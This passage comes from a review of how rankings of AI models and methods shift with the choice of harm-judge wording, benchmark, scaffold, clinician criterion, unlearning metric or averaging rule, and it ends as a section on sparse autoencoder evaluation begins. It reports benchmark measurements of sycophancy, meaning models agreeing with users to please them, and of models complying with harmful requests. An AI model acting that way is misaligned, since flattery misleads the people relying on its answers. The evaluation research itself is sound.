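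It isn't clear why version 3 was the strictest. Zhang suggests that its persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", made the judge stricter, but version 3 was also the strictest without a persona. One of its instructions without a persona reads "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level", which seems no stricter than its version 1 counterpart, "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition". The paper describes the messages that presented each request and response to the judge but doesn't print them, so a difference in those messages could also be responsible.

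Although the average rate doubled or tripled between some wordings, the order of the models barely changed. Six of the 12 wordings, including all four in version 3, give the same order. Each of the others differs from it by one swap or tie between adjacent models. Zhang reports a mean Kendall's tau of 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96.

The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the least stable of any pair. Zhang drew 1,000 random resamples of the requests, and in 83.6% of them at least two wordings disagreed about which of these models was safer. On the full set of requests, nine wordings rate GLM-5 as more harmful, two rate Sonnet as more harmful, and one ties them. The 83.6% figure doesn't mean that a change of wording usually reverses the pair, because a resample counts even if chance reverses the order under just one of the 12 wordings. For GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, the figure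 is 55.8%, even though no wording reverses them on the full set and only one ties them.

Whether the judge is told to assess each claim or give an overall verdict affects the comparison between GLM-5 and Sonnet more than it affects the average harmful rate. All six claim-by-claim wordings give GLM-5 a higher harmful rate than Sonnet, by 2.1 to 7.2 points. Under the six overall-verdict wordings, GLM-5's rate ranges from 1.8 points below Sonnet's to 1.2 points above, and in two cases the gap is 0.2 points, or less than one response in 400. A benchmark could therefore report a consistent ranking of the two models if it used only claim-by-claim judging, but would have to report a tie if it used overall verdicts. Sonnet was also the judge, so bias for or against its own responses could affect this comparison.

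DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every wording, by at least five points. MiniMax M2 had the lowest rate under 11 wordings and tied with GPT-4.1 under the other, but these two models changed order between wordings in 51.5% of resamples. Zhang describes both ends of the ranking as stable, though the low end appears less so. A firm choosing the safest of the six models should probably treat MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 as close.

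### How much of the swing is about copyright

A quarter of the HarmBench requests concern copyright, and the harmful rate for these varied by 39.6 points across the wordings. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. A 39.6-point change in a quarter of the requests changes the overall rate by 9.9 points. The averages in the table above range over 11.9 points, so copyright probably accounts for about four-fifths of that range.

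Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether these responses are harmful, for instance when a model paraphrases a protected text. The judge's definition also fits them badly because it covers "actionable information" that enables a harm, whereas any harm from a page of a novel lies in reproducing it. A judge has to interpret the definition broadly to cover such cases, and small changes in phrasing may affect how broadly it does so.

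The result is therefore less worrying for someone who mainly cares about weapons or hacking. The judge labelled 15.0% of responses to cybercrime requests harmful on average, and rewording moved that rate by only 3.5 points. For chemical and biological requests, the swing was 4.3 points. Harassment had no swing because the judge labelled no responses harmful under any wording. Zhang doesn't publish a model ranking that excludes copyright requests, which would show whether the unsettled pairs depend on them.

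### Changing the judge model as well

Zhang also divided the same 12 wordings among three judges. Sonnet still used versions 1 and 2 of the claim-by-claim instructions, MiniMax M2 used versions 1 and 2 of the overall-verdict instructions, and GLM-5 used version 3 of all the instructions. Mean tau fell from 0.89 to 0.74, meaning that the share of model pairs ordered differently under two configurations rose from about 5% to 13%.

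Sonnet was a stricter judge than either GLM-5 or MiniMax when given the same wordings, although it labelled the fewest responses harmful in this experiment. GLM-5 labelled 14.2% harmful, MiniMax 8.6% and Sonnet 7.9%, but GLM-5 had been given the strictest wordings. In the main experiment, Sonnet labelled 17.0% harmful with GLM-5's wordings and 11.6% with MiniMax's. Comparing the judges' averages without accounting for the wording would therefore give the wrong order of strictness.

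The fall in tau is better evidence that the judge model affects the ranking, because both experiments used the same set of wordings. The size of the effect is still uncertain, because each judge was given only four wordings and all three judges were also among the models being ranked.

### Five benchmarks taken apart

Harm benchmarks usually differ in both their requests and their judges. To separate the two, Khan and Hadfield-Menell split each of five benchmarks into a prompt set and a scoring procedure, then tested all 25 combinations. All five benchmarks take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect them to measure much the same thing. The tests covered 13 small, open-weight models: four ordinary chat models, three "abliterated" models (altered so that they rarely refuse), and six popular fine-tuned versions, including some for finance or medicine.

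The scoring procedures use very different thresholds for calling a response unsafe. These are the approximate results for one set of responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts.

| Scoring procedure | What counts as unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any sort of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
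| HEx-PHI | Substantial compliance against policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions procedure labels almost everything unsafe regardless of the prompts, so it barely distinguishes between models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their rankings but kept its prompts.

The paper compared the effects of a benchmark's scoring procedure and prompt set by swapping one, holding the other fixed, and measuring how much each model's unsafe rate varied. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when the scoring procedure changed and 0.099 when the prompt set changed. However, the scoring procedure had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and a one-sided test gave a borderline p-value of 0.05. The paper calls the comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive". The comparison also concerns unsafe rates, which can shift without changing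 the models' ranks.

Stability across prompt sets doesn't necessarily make a scoring procedure better. JailbreakBench's procedure was the most stable, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict threshold, but a procedure that rarely labels anything unsafe has little room to vary. The ForbiddenQuestions procedure would also look good by this measure because it gives nearly everything the same label.

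The scoring procedures disagreed most on HarmEval's prompts, which were selected with a classifier for toxic language, and least on those from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, which were chosen so that a model could give a specific answer. A judge has more to interpret when a request sounds toxic but has no clear harmful answer.

The rankings followed a pattern similar to Zhang's. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. The middle of the table was much less stable. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, spanned nine of the 13 rank positions, and two other fine-tuned models spanned six each. These ranges cover 20 combinations in which both the prompts and the scoring changed, so they don't show which caused the shifts. They also reflect only each model's best and worst ranks. The standard deviation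 of WiroAI-Finance's rank was about 2.6 places, which is still too much to tell whether fine-tuning made a model less safe than its neighbours.

### Whether benchmarks agree about a kind of harm

Many safety claims concern one kind of harm, such as fraud or privacy violations. Two benchmarks that both measure a model's willingness to help with fraud should rank models similarly on fraud. But the rankings might agree only because some models refuse everything and others refuse nothing. A better test is whether the two benchmarks' fraud rankings agree with each other more closely than one benchmark's fraud ranking agrees with its rankings for other harms.

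The psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed this kind of comparison in 1959 under the name "multitrait-multimethod". Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat kinds of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. Let *R*(*b*, *c*) be benchmark *b*'s ranking of the 13 models on category *c*, and let ρ be Spearman's correlation. For each category, they calculate

$$\text{Convergent}(c)=\text{mean of }\rho\big(R(b,c),R(b',c)\big)\text{ over pairs of benchmarks } b\neq b'$$

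$$\text{Discriminant}(c)=\text{mean of }\rho\big(R(b,c),R(b,c')\big)\text{ over benchmarks } b\text{ and categories } c'\neq c$$

A category passes if its convergent correlation is higher than its discriminant correlation.

| Category | Convergent | Discriminant | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
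| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

The top seven rows are too close to rank reliably. With 13 models, a correlation near 0.8 can easily be off by 0.1, and the largest gap among these categories is 0.03. The abliterated models probably also raise the values in both columns, because a model that refuses almost nothing ranks near the bottom in every category. These results don't justify concluding that benchmarks measure fraud validly but not malware.

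In the last three rows, by contrast, one benchmark's privacy ranking resembles its own rankings for other harms (0.685) much more than it resembles another benchmark's privacy ranking (0.290). If a model ranks first for privacy on one of these benchmarks, that is little reason to expect the same result on another.

Many of the responses that the scoring procedures disagreed about most answered questions about how someone might use surveillance cameras or a data breach to obtain private information. This seems to be partly because some procedures penalise any substantive explanation, while others penalise a response only if it gives usable steps. The procedures also disagreed about models that refused and then explained the issue, and about whether a user's stated wish to misuse information should count against a harmless answer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, so the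 prompts under "privacy" in different sets may not concern the same thing.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* finds similar disagreement on a larger scale. It compares the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and shows that benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlate weakly. For example, ranking models by accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias, produces a ranking closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is still often the only bias result in commercial model releases. The paper cautions that a weak correlation doesn't by itself make either benchmark invalid.

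### Whether one safety score carries over to other tests

If benchmarks measure different things, a model's average score may not predict its score on a new benchmark very well. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) estimated how well such an average generalizes. Gringras tested six models on social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and appropriate refusal. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to produce one answer.

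The estimate uses a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. In its standard form, for four scaffolds and four benchmarks, it is

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_{ms}/4+\sigma^2_{mb}/4+\sigma^2_e/16}$$

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models' overall levels of safety. The terms σ²ₘₛ and σ²ₘᵦ measure how much the differences between models change across scaffolds and benchmarks, respectively, and σ²ₑ is the remaining variance. A *G* of 1 means the average would rank models the same way on any similar set of tests, and a *G* of 0 means it gives no information about their order on other tests.

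Gringras estimates generalizability at 0.251, with changes between benchmarks as the largest source of error. Using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise it to only about 0.51. But the 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879 because the calculation uses only five models. Leaving out the sycophancy test raises the estimate to 0.58. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as showing "near-zero" generalizability, which matches the estimate before Gringras excluded faulty records. The current result gives no good reason to rely on a combined safety score, but it doesn't establish that such a score is useless.

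The sycophancy results include a clearer reversal. When models answered 500 multiple-choice questions directly, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion most often (49.0%), followed by GPT-5.2 (42.5%). Gringras then used a scaffold that splits each question into parts and usually hides the answer options until the final step. GPT-5.2 rose to 45.8%, while Opus fell to 32.2%, behind both GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2. A firm that planned to use this scaffold but chose Opus based on the direct-answer scores would have picked the wrong model by this measure.

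Gringras reports another change of leader in a smaller experiment with 70 sycophancy questions. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% when the questions were multiple-choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% when the models answered in their own words. This is weaker evidence that the format determines which model leads. Opus had led on the 500 multiple-choice questions, so GPT-5.2's lead may depend on which 70 questions the experiment used. The scoring also changed with the format, since a language model judged the free answers.

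### Clinicians' preferences and their safety ratings

Using human experts as judges doesn't remove the problem if they are answering a different question. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians. For each choice, a clinician saw two answers to a medical question, without knowing which models wrote them, and picked the better one. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores marking clinically meaningful failures.

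The preference ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength βᵢ such that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

GPT-OSS-120B ranked first of 12 models by preference, with a strength of 0.82. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second with 0.73, so GPT-OSS-120B would beat it about 52% of the time. But 18.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's harmlessness ratings were failures, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 11th by preference but had one of the lowest failure rates, at 6.8%.

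For the 12 models in the published table, Spearman's rho between the preference order and the order by harmlessness failures is about 0.06. This result depends heavily on GPT-OSS-120B, without which rho rises to 0.38. The paper's plot shows a correlation of −0.64, which doesn't fit the table.

When clinicians gave two answers different harmlessness ratings, they chose the more harmless one about 93% of the time, so their individual choices don't support the conclusion that they prefer dangerous answers. They chose the answer they had rated less harmless in only 4.0% of all comparisons. In another 42%, they had rated the two answers equally harmless, so the choice had to rest on something else.

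The gap between the two rankings may therefore come partly from differences in the cases used to test each model. Different specialties tested different models, and harmlessness failures made up 31.2% of ratings in pathology but only 1.4% in reproductive health. A model tested on more pathology questions would look more harmful even if it were no worse than the others. This problem affects a preference vote less than a failure rate pooled over all questions, because a vote compares two answers to the same question. Elhassan and colleagues warn that their table is not a direct comparison of the models' safety.

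They also built an adjusted leaderboard by reversing the vote whenever a clinician preferred one answer but rated the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then recalculating the models' strengths. This moved several more cautious models up and some popular ones down. The adjustment is sensible because it uses both judgments from the same clinician on the same case. However, it leaves the many votes with tied safety ratings unchanged, so the new ranking still largely reflects preference.

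### What disagreement says about error

One wording labels 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, and the other labels 37.5%. If both are meant to measure the same thing, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Zhang had no human labels and concludes that benchmarks are "under-specified" rather than inaccurate. The same limit applies to Khan and Hadfield-Menell, who compared scoring procedures with one another, not with an independent reference.

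Agreement between judges wouldn't show that their judgments are correct. All four of Zhang's version 3 wordings give similar rates and the same order of models, but they use the same judge, so they could all be affected by the same mistakes. Averaging all 12 wordings would give a steadier number, but it would still be wrong if most of them were too strict.

Human labels let researchers tell which judge is closer to a stated standard. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, tested one judge model on 236 responses that people had labelled. With a general safety instruction, the judge matched the human labels on 87.29% of the responses. With a detailed list of harms and exceptions written for each request, it matched them on 95.34%, or 19 more responses. Without the labels, the researchers would have known only that the judge sometimes gave different answers under the two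 instructions.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a human annotator labelled 185 responses without seeing the language-model judge's verdicts. The annotator and the judge agreed closely on which responses were unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A keyword detector had marked fewer than 1% of the study's responses as unsafe. The human labels are good evidence that the detector was missing harmful responses, rather than that the judge was wrongly flagging safe ones.

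A judge that agrees closely with people overall can still rank models wrongly, because its error rates can differ from model to model, as with jailbreaks. To decide between GLM-5 and Sonnet, researchers would need human labels for both models' responses, especially those on which the 12 wordings disagree. They should also label some responses on which all the wordings agree, in case the judge is consistently wrong. Since most of the disagreement seems to concern copyright, they would first need to tell annotators whether a paraphrased page of a novel counts as harm.

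## Unlearning methods ranked by forgetting, privacy and retained ability

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. A person may ask a firm to delete their records, or a developer may want to remove information about making pathogens from a model. Retraining without the data would achieve this, but it costs too much for a large model, so researchers edit the existing model instead. Harm benchmarks often lack an independent right answer, but unlearning researchers can create one by training a small model without the data and comparing the edited model with it. Even so, their rankings of unlearning methods depend heavily on the metric.

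### What unlearning should achieve

An unlearned model should no longer produce the forgotten data, should show no detectable sign of having trained on it, and should keep its other abilities. Benchmarks usually score these goals as forgetting, privacy and utility, and the goals can conflict. A model that answers every question about a deleted person with gibberish has forgotten that person, but the gibberish reveals the removal, because a model that had never seen the data would answer fluently and sometimes guess right.

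These are the main metrics for forgetting and privacy.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the model is to give the original answer word for word |
| ROUGE | How far the words of the model's answer overlap with the original |
| Exact memorization | The share of the original answer's words that the model predicts correctly, given the words before each one |
| Extraction strength | How little of the original answer the model needs before it can complete the rest exactly |
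| Truth ratio | The probability of a correct answer, divided by the combined probability of that answer and a similar wrong one |
| Membership inference | How well an attacker can use the model's confidence to tell forgotten examples from similar ones it never saw |

Extraction strength is 1 − *k*/|*y*|, where |*y*| is the number of words in the original answer and *k* is how many of its first words the model needs to reproduce the rest. A model that needs the first five words of a 20-word answer scores 0.75.

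Membership inference is usually measured by AUC, the chance that the attacker rates a random forgotten example as more likely to have been in the training data than a random unseen one. At 0.5, the attacker is only guessing. A value well below 0.5 also reveals which examples were forgotten, because the model is then less confident on them than on unseen ones. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a public unlearning competition, therefore penalised deviation from 0.5 in either direction.

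Low scores on the forgetting metrics can be misleading. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples involving fictitious people. One unlearned model answered a question about a man's parents by repeating the word "always", and its probability, ROUGE and truth ratio scores were all zero, which counts as perfect forgetting. Another model was supposed to forget which language an author writes in. Its probability score fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and its ROUGE score from 1.00 to 0.20, yet it still gave the fact in different words, replying that she mainly writes in English.

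### Testing the metrics themselves

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics on models whose knowledge they controlled. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and tried to make a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters forget a tenth of these authors. They released more than 450 models.

Sixty of these models test whether a metric is faithful, meaning that it scores models that have the knowledge higher than models that lack it. Thirty had trained on the facts to be forgotten, some of them in paraphrased or biographical form. The other thirty had trained on similar material without those facts, such as wrong answers or celebrity biographies, so a metric that measured only familiarity with the format could not separate the two groups. Faithfulness is the chance that a random model from the first group scores higher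 than a random one from the second.

The remaining models, about 400, had gone through various unlearning methods. Dorna and colleagues used them to test whether each metric is robust, meaning that a model that counts as having forgotten under the metric still does after someone alters it. For each metric, they kept only models that had lost no more than 20% of their utility and that counted as having forgotten under that metric. They then altered these models in two ways.

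The first alteration was relearning, in which the model trains briefly on the forgotten data again. If its score rises faster than that of a model that never saw the data, some knowledge had probably survived. The second was quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. Quantization adds no information, so the score should not rise at all. With *m* for the metric's score, the two measures are

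$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{rise in } m \text{ for the never-trained model}}{\text{rise in } m \text{ for the unlearned model}},\,1\right)\qquad Q=\min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\,1\right)$$

The paper prints the second ratio with its numerator and denominator swapped, but its explanation and plots match the version given here. If relearning raises the score by 0.4 for the unlearned model and by 0.2 for the model that never saw the data, *R* is 0.5.

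| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (four versions) | 0.81–0.93 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.40–0.59 | 0.61–0.71 |

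The test has no pass mark, but Dorna and colleagues single out extraction strength and exact memorization as particularly reliable. Of the 12 metrics, truth ratio is the most faithful and the probability of a paraphrased answer is the least faithful, yet the two tie overall.

Membership inference separates the two groups of 30 well, because models are more confident about text they have trained on. It differs from the other metrics mainly in doing badly on quantization. The two plain probability metrics also do badly there, while the metrics that depend on which words the model picks score at least 0.85. This is probably because rounding the weights undoes some of the small edits made during unlearning, and the model's confidence in the forgotten text recovers before its choice of words changes. Truth ratio also uses probabilities, but it compares two answers, so a shift that affects both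 largely cancels out.

A metric can score higher on robustness, as defined here, by being less sensitive. One that always gave the same score would be perfectly robust, which is why Dorna and colleagues combine robustness with faithfulness.

The results didn't carry over well when *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 13 metrics on a model that handles both images and text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, came first. A version of ROUGE came second, although ROUGE had ranked eighth of 12 in the earlier test. Three of the membership inference metrics that had done badly under quantization (0.48 to 0.56) now scored 0.96 to 0.99. A fourth, Min-K%++, came last overall in both tests. Extraction strength and exact memorization were not among the 13, so their lead remains untested on such models.

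### How the order of methods changes

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO lower the probability of the original answers, and UNDIAL does so more gently by training the model on adjusted versions of its own outputs. AltPO trains the model to prefer invented alternatives, while IdkNLL and IdkDPO train it to reply "I don't know". RMU disrupts the model's internal response to the material it is meant to forget.

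The forgetting score combines the four metrics that performed best overall in the validation test. The privacy score uses four membership inference tests to measure how closely the model matches one trained without the data. Utility covers knowledge of other authors and the world, and whether the model still writes fluently when asked about the forgotten authors.

| Method | Aggregate | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
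|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.53 (1st) | 0.32 (6th) | 0.63 (1st) | 1.00 (1st) |
| RMU | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.47 (5th) | 0.50 (2nd) | 0.61 (8th) |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 (3rd) | 0.27 (7th) | 0.48 (3rd) | 0.78 (7th) |
| AltPO | 0.15 (joint 4th) | 0.63 (2nd) | 0.06 (joint 5th) | 0.95 (joint 3rd) |
| IdkNLL | 0.15 (joint 4th) | 0.08 (8th) | 0.17 (4th) | 0.93 (5th) |
| NPO | 0.15 (joint 4th) | 0.52 (4th) | 0.06 (joint 5th) | 0.99 (2nd) |
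| IdkDPO | 0.14 (7th) | 0.56 (3rd) | 0.06 (joint 5th) | 0.95 (joint 3rd) |
| GradDiff | 0.01 (8th) | 0.97 (1st) | 0.00 (8th) | 0.79 (6th) |
| *Trained without the data* | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Ranking the methods by forgetting and by privacy gives largely opposite orders, with a Kendall's tau-b of −0.57. GradDiff's rank changes the most, from first on forgetting to last on both privacy and the aggregate score. When Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of the aggregate, GradDiff came first with a score of 0.87 and SimNPO fell from first to sixth. The resulting order matched the ranking by forgetting alone.

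The last row of the table explains much of this. A model that never saw the data scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because it can guess parts of the answers. Six of the eight methods score higher, so they have made the model worse at these questions than if it had never trained on them. This raises their forgetting scores but lowers their privacy scores. SimNPO's mediocre forgetting score of 0.32 is almost exactly what a model without the data would get.

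The way Dorna and colleagues tuned the methods may exaggerate GradDiff's failure on privacy. They allowed 27 trials per method and kept the settings with the best combination of forgetting and utility. They left out privacy because measuring it requires a model trained without the data to be forgotten, which a developer would not normally have. This selection favours aggressive settings, so a gentler version of GradDiff might have scored better on privacy.

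### How the averaging rule can decide the winner

Suppose method A scores 0.90 on forgetting and 0.20 on utility, while method B scores 0.70 and 0.35. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number. The harmonic mean of *n* scores is

$$\text{HM}=\frac{n}{1/s_1+1/s_2+\dots+1/s_n}$$

which a single low score pulls down sharply.

| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
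|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.550 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.47 |

Method A wins under the arithmetic mean and B under the harmonic mean, although every measurement is the same.

OpenUnlearning uses the harmonic mean so that a method needs good scores on everything to rank highly. A method with a privacy score of 0.06 can't get an aggregate above 0.16 even if its other two scores are perfect, which is why AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO are almost level. If the three published scores were combined with the arithmetic mean instead, SimNPO would stay first with 0.65, but GradDiff would rise from last to second with 0.59 and RMU would drop from second to fourth.

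Dorna and colleagues say they follow the ranking procedure of the SemEval competition. However, according to *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), one of the entries, the competition's final score was the arithmetic mean of three components, only one of which used the harmonic mean.

Chen and colleagues rank ten unlearning methods by the arithmetic mean of their scores and warn that the ranking depends on this choice. GD (their name for GradDiff) and MIP-Editor tie for first with 0.647. Under the harmonic mean, MIP-Editor would lead alone with 0.61, and GD would fall to fifth with 0.59. The aggregate also has a more basic problem that needs fixing whichever mean it uses. The original model, with no unlearning, scores 0.622, higher than three of the methods. The ideal result, a model trained without the data, scores 0.638, which is lower than three of them.

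The first large unlearning competition, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, ranked methods by multiplying a forgetting score by measures of retained accuracy. Its 1,121 teams were given a model that estimates people's ages from photographs and had to make it forget some of those people. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring. For each forgotten photograph, an attacker tried to distinguish the outputs of many unlearned models from those of many models retrained without the forgotten people, and a method earned more points the more often the attacker failed. The organisers averaged these points and multiplied the result by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to retraining, once for the remaining training data and once for new data. The method with the best forgetting score lost the most from this adjustment, probably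 because it removed 99% of the model's weights.

The leading methods ranked in the same order under every version of this test except the one that needed the least compute, which underrated one of them. The competition had used that version. A simpler metric, the most common in the field at the time, compares only the average accuracy of the unlearned and retrained models on the forgotten data. Several methods with similar results on this metric had very different forgetting scores.

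### Whether the knowledge is still inside the model

All these metrics measure a model's outputs, so they can miss knowledge that the model still holds internally. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested this on image classifiers that had to forget whole classes, such as aeroplanes. They used a linear probe, which meant freezing each network's internal layers, training a new final layer on all the classes, and measuring its accuracy on the forgotten ones.

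The table shows percent accuracy on the forgotten class in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The figures are averages over forgetting each class in turn. The original model scored 94.0 on both tests.

| Method | Normal output | Linear probe | Probe's distance from retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 0.0 | 61.8 | 15.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 10.3 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 2.6 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 7.9 |
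| Further training on the other classes | 47.7 | 89.7 | 12.4 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 15.1 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 15.2 |
| *Retrained without the class* | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 |

Every method's score changes under the probe, and the order changes too, though mostly because the probe separates methods that tied by output. Five methods have perfect scores by output but range from 62% to 93% under the probe. Further training on the other classes is by far the worst method by output, but it ranks ahead of random labels and SalUn under the probe. The order reverses more clearly on CIFAR-100, when the models had to forget ten of the 100 classes. Random labels did better than UNSIR by output (0.0% versus 14.6%) but worse under the probe (72.1% versus 67.6%).

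Most of these methods seem to work by suppressing the forgotten class in the final layer while leaving the earlier layers able to recognise it. Gao and colleagues confirmed that this is enough to pass the usual test, which measures output accuracy on the forgotten class. Most methods still brought that accuracy to zero or close to it when they could change only the final layer.

However, a model can have a high probe score without remembering the class. The model retrained without pictures of aeroplanes still reaches 77.4%, because features learned from other pictures help it to recognise them. If the goal is to match that model, SCRUB is the best method because its probe score is closest to 77.4%. SVD, which has the lowest probe score, then moves from first to last, though random labels and SalUn are less than half a point ahead of it.

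Gao and colleagues also propose a change to existing methods that ties the final layer to the average internal response for each class, so that a method cannot succeed by altering the final layer alone. For UNSIR on CIFAR-10, this raises output accuracy on the forgotten class from 0.5% to 12.9% but lowers the probe's accuracy from 85.3% to 31.2%. The original version therefore ranks better on output accuracy but worse on the probe. Gao and colleagues say the modified methods consistently score below the retrained model on the probe, but two of the five score above it in this experiment, at about 85%.

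Internal tests don't always distinguish between unlearning methods. *RULER* (2026) compared four methods and found no significant difference between any two of them on its internal metrics or on membership inference, although they retained different amounts of accuracy.

### Whether there should be one order at all

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the term "unlearning" is used for two different problems. If so, it is a mistake to look for a single best method. "Untraining" removes the effect of particular examples, as when a person asks a firm to delete their data. The target is a model trained on everything except those examples. "Unlearning", in the paper's narrower sense, removes a whole subject or behaviour, of which the examples supplied for removal are only a sample. The target is a model trained on no examples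 of that subject or behaviour.

Suppose a developer lists 400 documents about pathogens for unlearning, but the model learned the same facts from thousands of others. A model trained without the 400 would know almost as much, so untraining requires little or no change, while removing the hazardous knowledge requires a large one. Membership inference on the 400 documents is a reasonable test of untraining but the wrong test for hazardous knowledge, because a model could pass it and still explain how to make a pathogen.

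This is a good reason to drop privacy from the aggregate when the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge. GradDiff would then lead the OpenUnlearning table, but that wouldn't make it the best choice. TOFU uses invented authors, so the forget set contains everything the model ever learned about them, and the two problems are the same there. TOFU therefore can't show whether a method removes knowledge that the model also learned from other data. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) suggests that this matters. It scored unlearned models on the forgotten text and on closely related text, and none of the seven metrics it tested gave consistent results on both in every setting.

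A separate ranking for each purpose would remove some of the conflict, but researchers also disagree about how to measure success at a single purpose. *PrivUn* (2026) covers only privacy, and it rejects Min-K, a standard membership inference score, as a gold standard. It tests instead whether an attacker can recover personal details, such as those in emails from the energy company Enron, because recovering them is what would harm a person.

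## Sparse autoencoders ranked by a suite of indirect tests

A linear probe, like the one Gao and colleagues used to find forgotten classes inside image classifiers, can only detect things that researchers have already labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that needs no labels and rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions, each of which should ideally correspond to one concept. Safety researchers hope SAEs will help them understand what a language model represents, including things they had not thought to look for. There are many SAE designs, but they are hard to rank because nobody knows which concepts a real language model uses.

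### What an SAE does and how SAEBench scores it

A language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, at every layer for each piece of text it processes. In Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model used for most of the results below, the list has 2,304 numbers. The model appears to represent many more concepts than that, so each number contributes to several concepts and means little by itself.

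An SAE's encoder turns the activation *x* into a much longer list *z*, often with tens of thousands of entries called latents, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction for each latent, and adds up the directions of the active latents to approximate the original activation:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets small or negative values to zero. Training reduces the difference between *x* and its reconstruction while limiting the number of active latents, usually to between 20 and 200. If this works, one latent might be active only on text about baseball.

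A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well on reconstruction and sparsity without learning meaningful latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited latents could reproduce every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, which would explain nothing. Sparsity can also distort the latents. If one latent responds to words starting with S and another responds to a particular S-word, the SAE can use one fewer active latent by switching off the first whenever the second is on. The "starts with S" latent then fails to activate on an arbitrary few percent of S-words, a fault known as absorption.

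SAEBench therefore scores SAEs with eight metrics, most of which test indirectly whether latents match concepts. These five matter most here:

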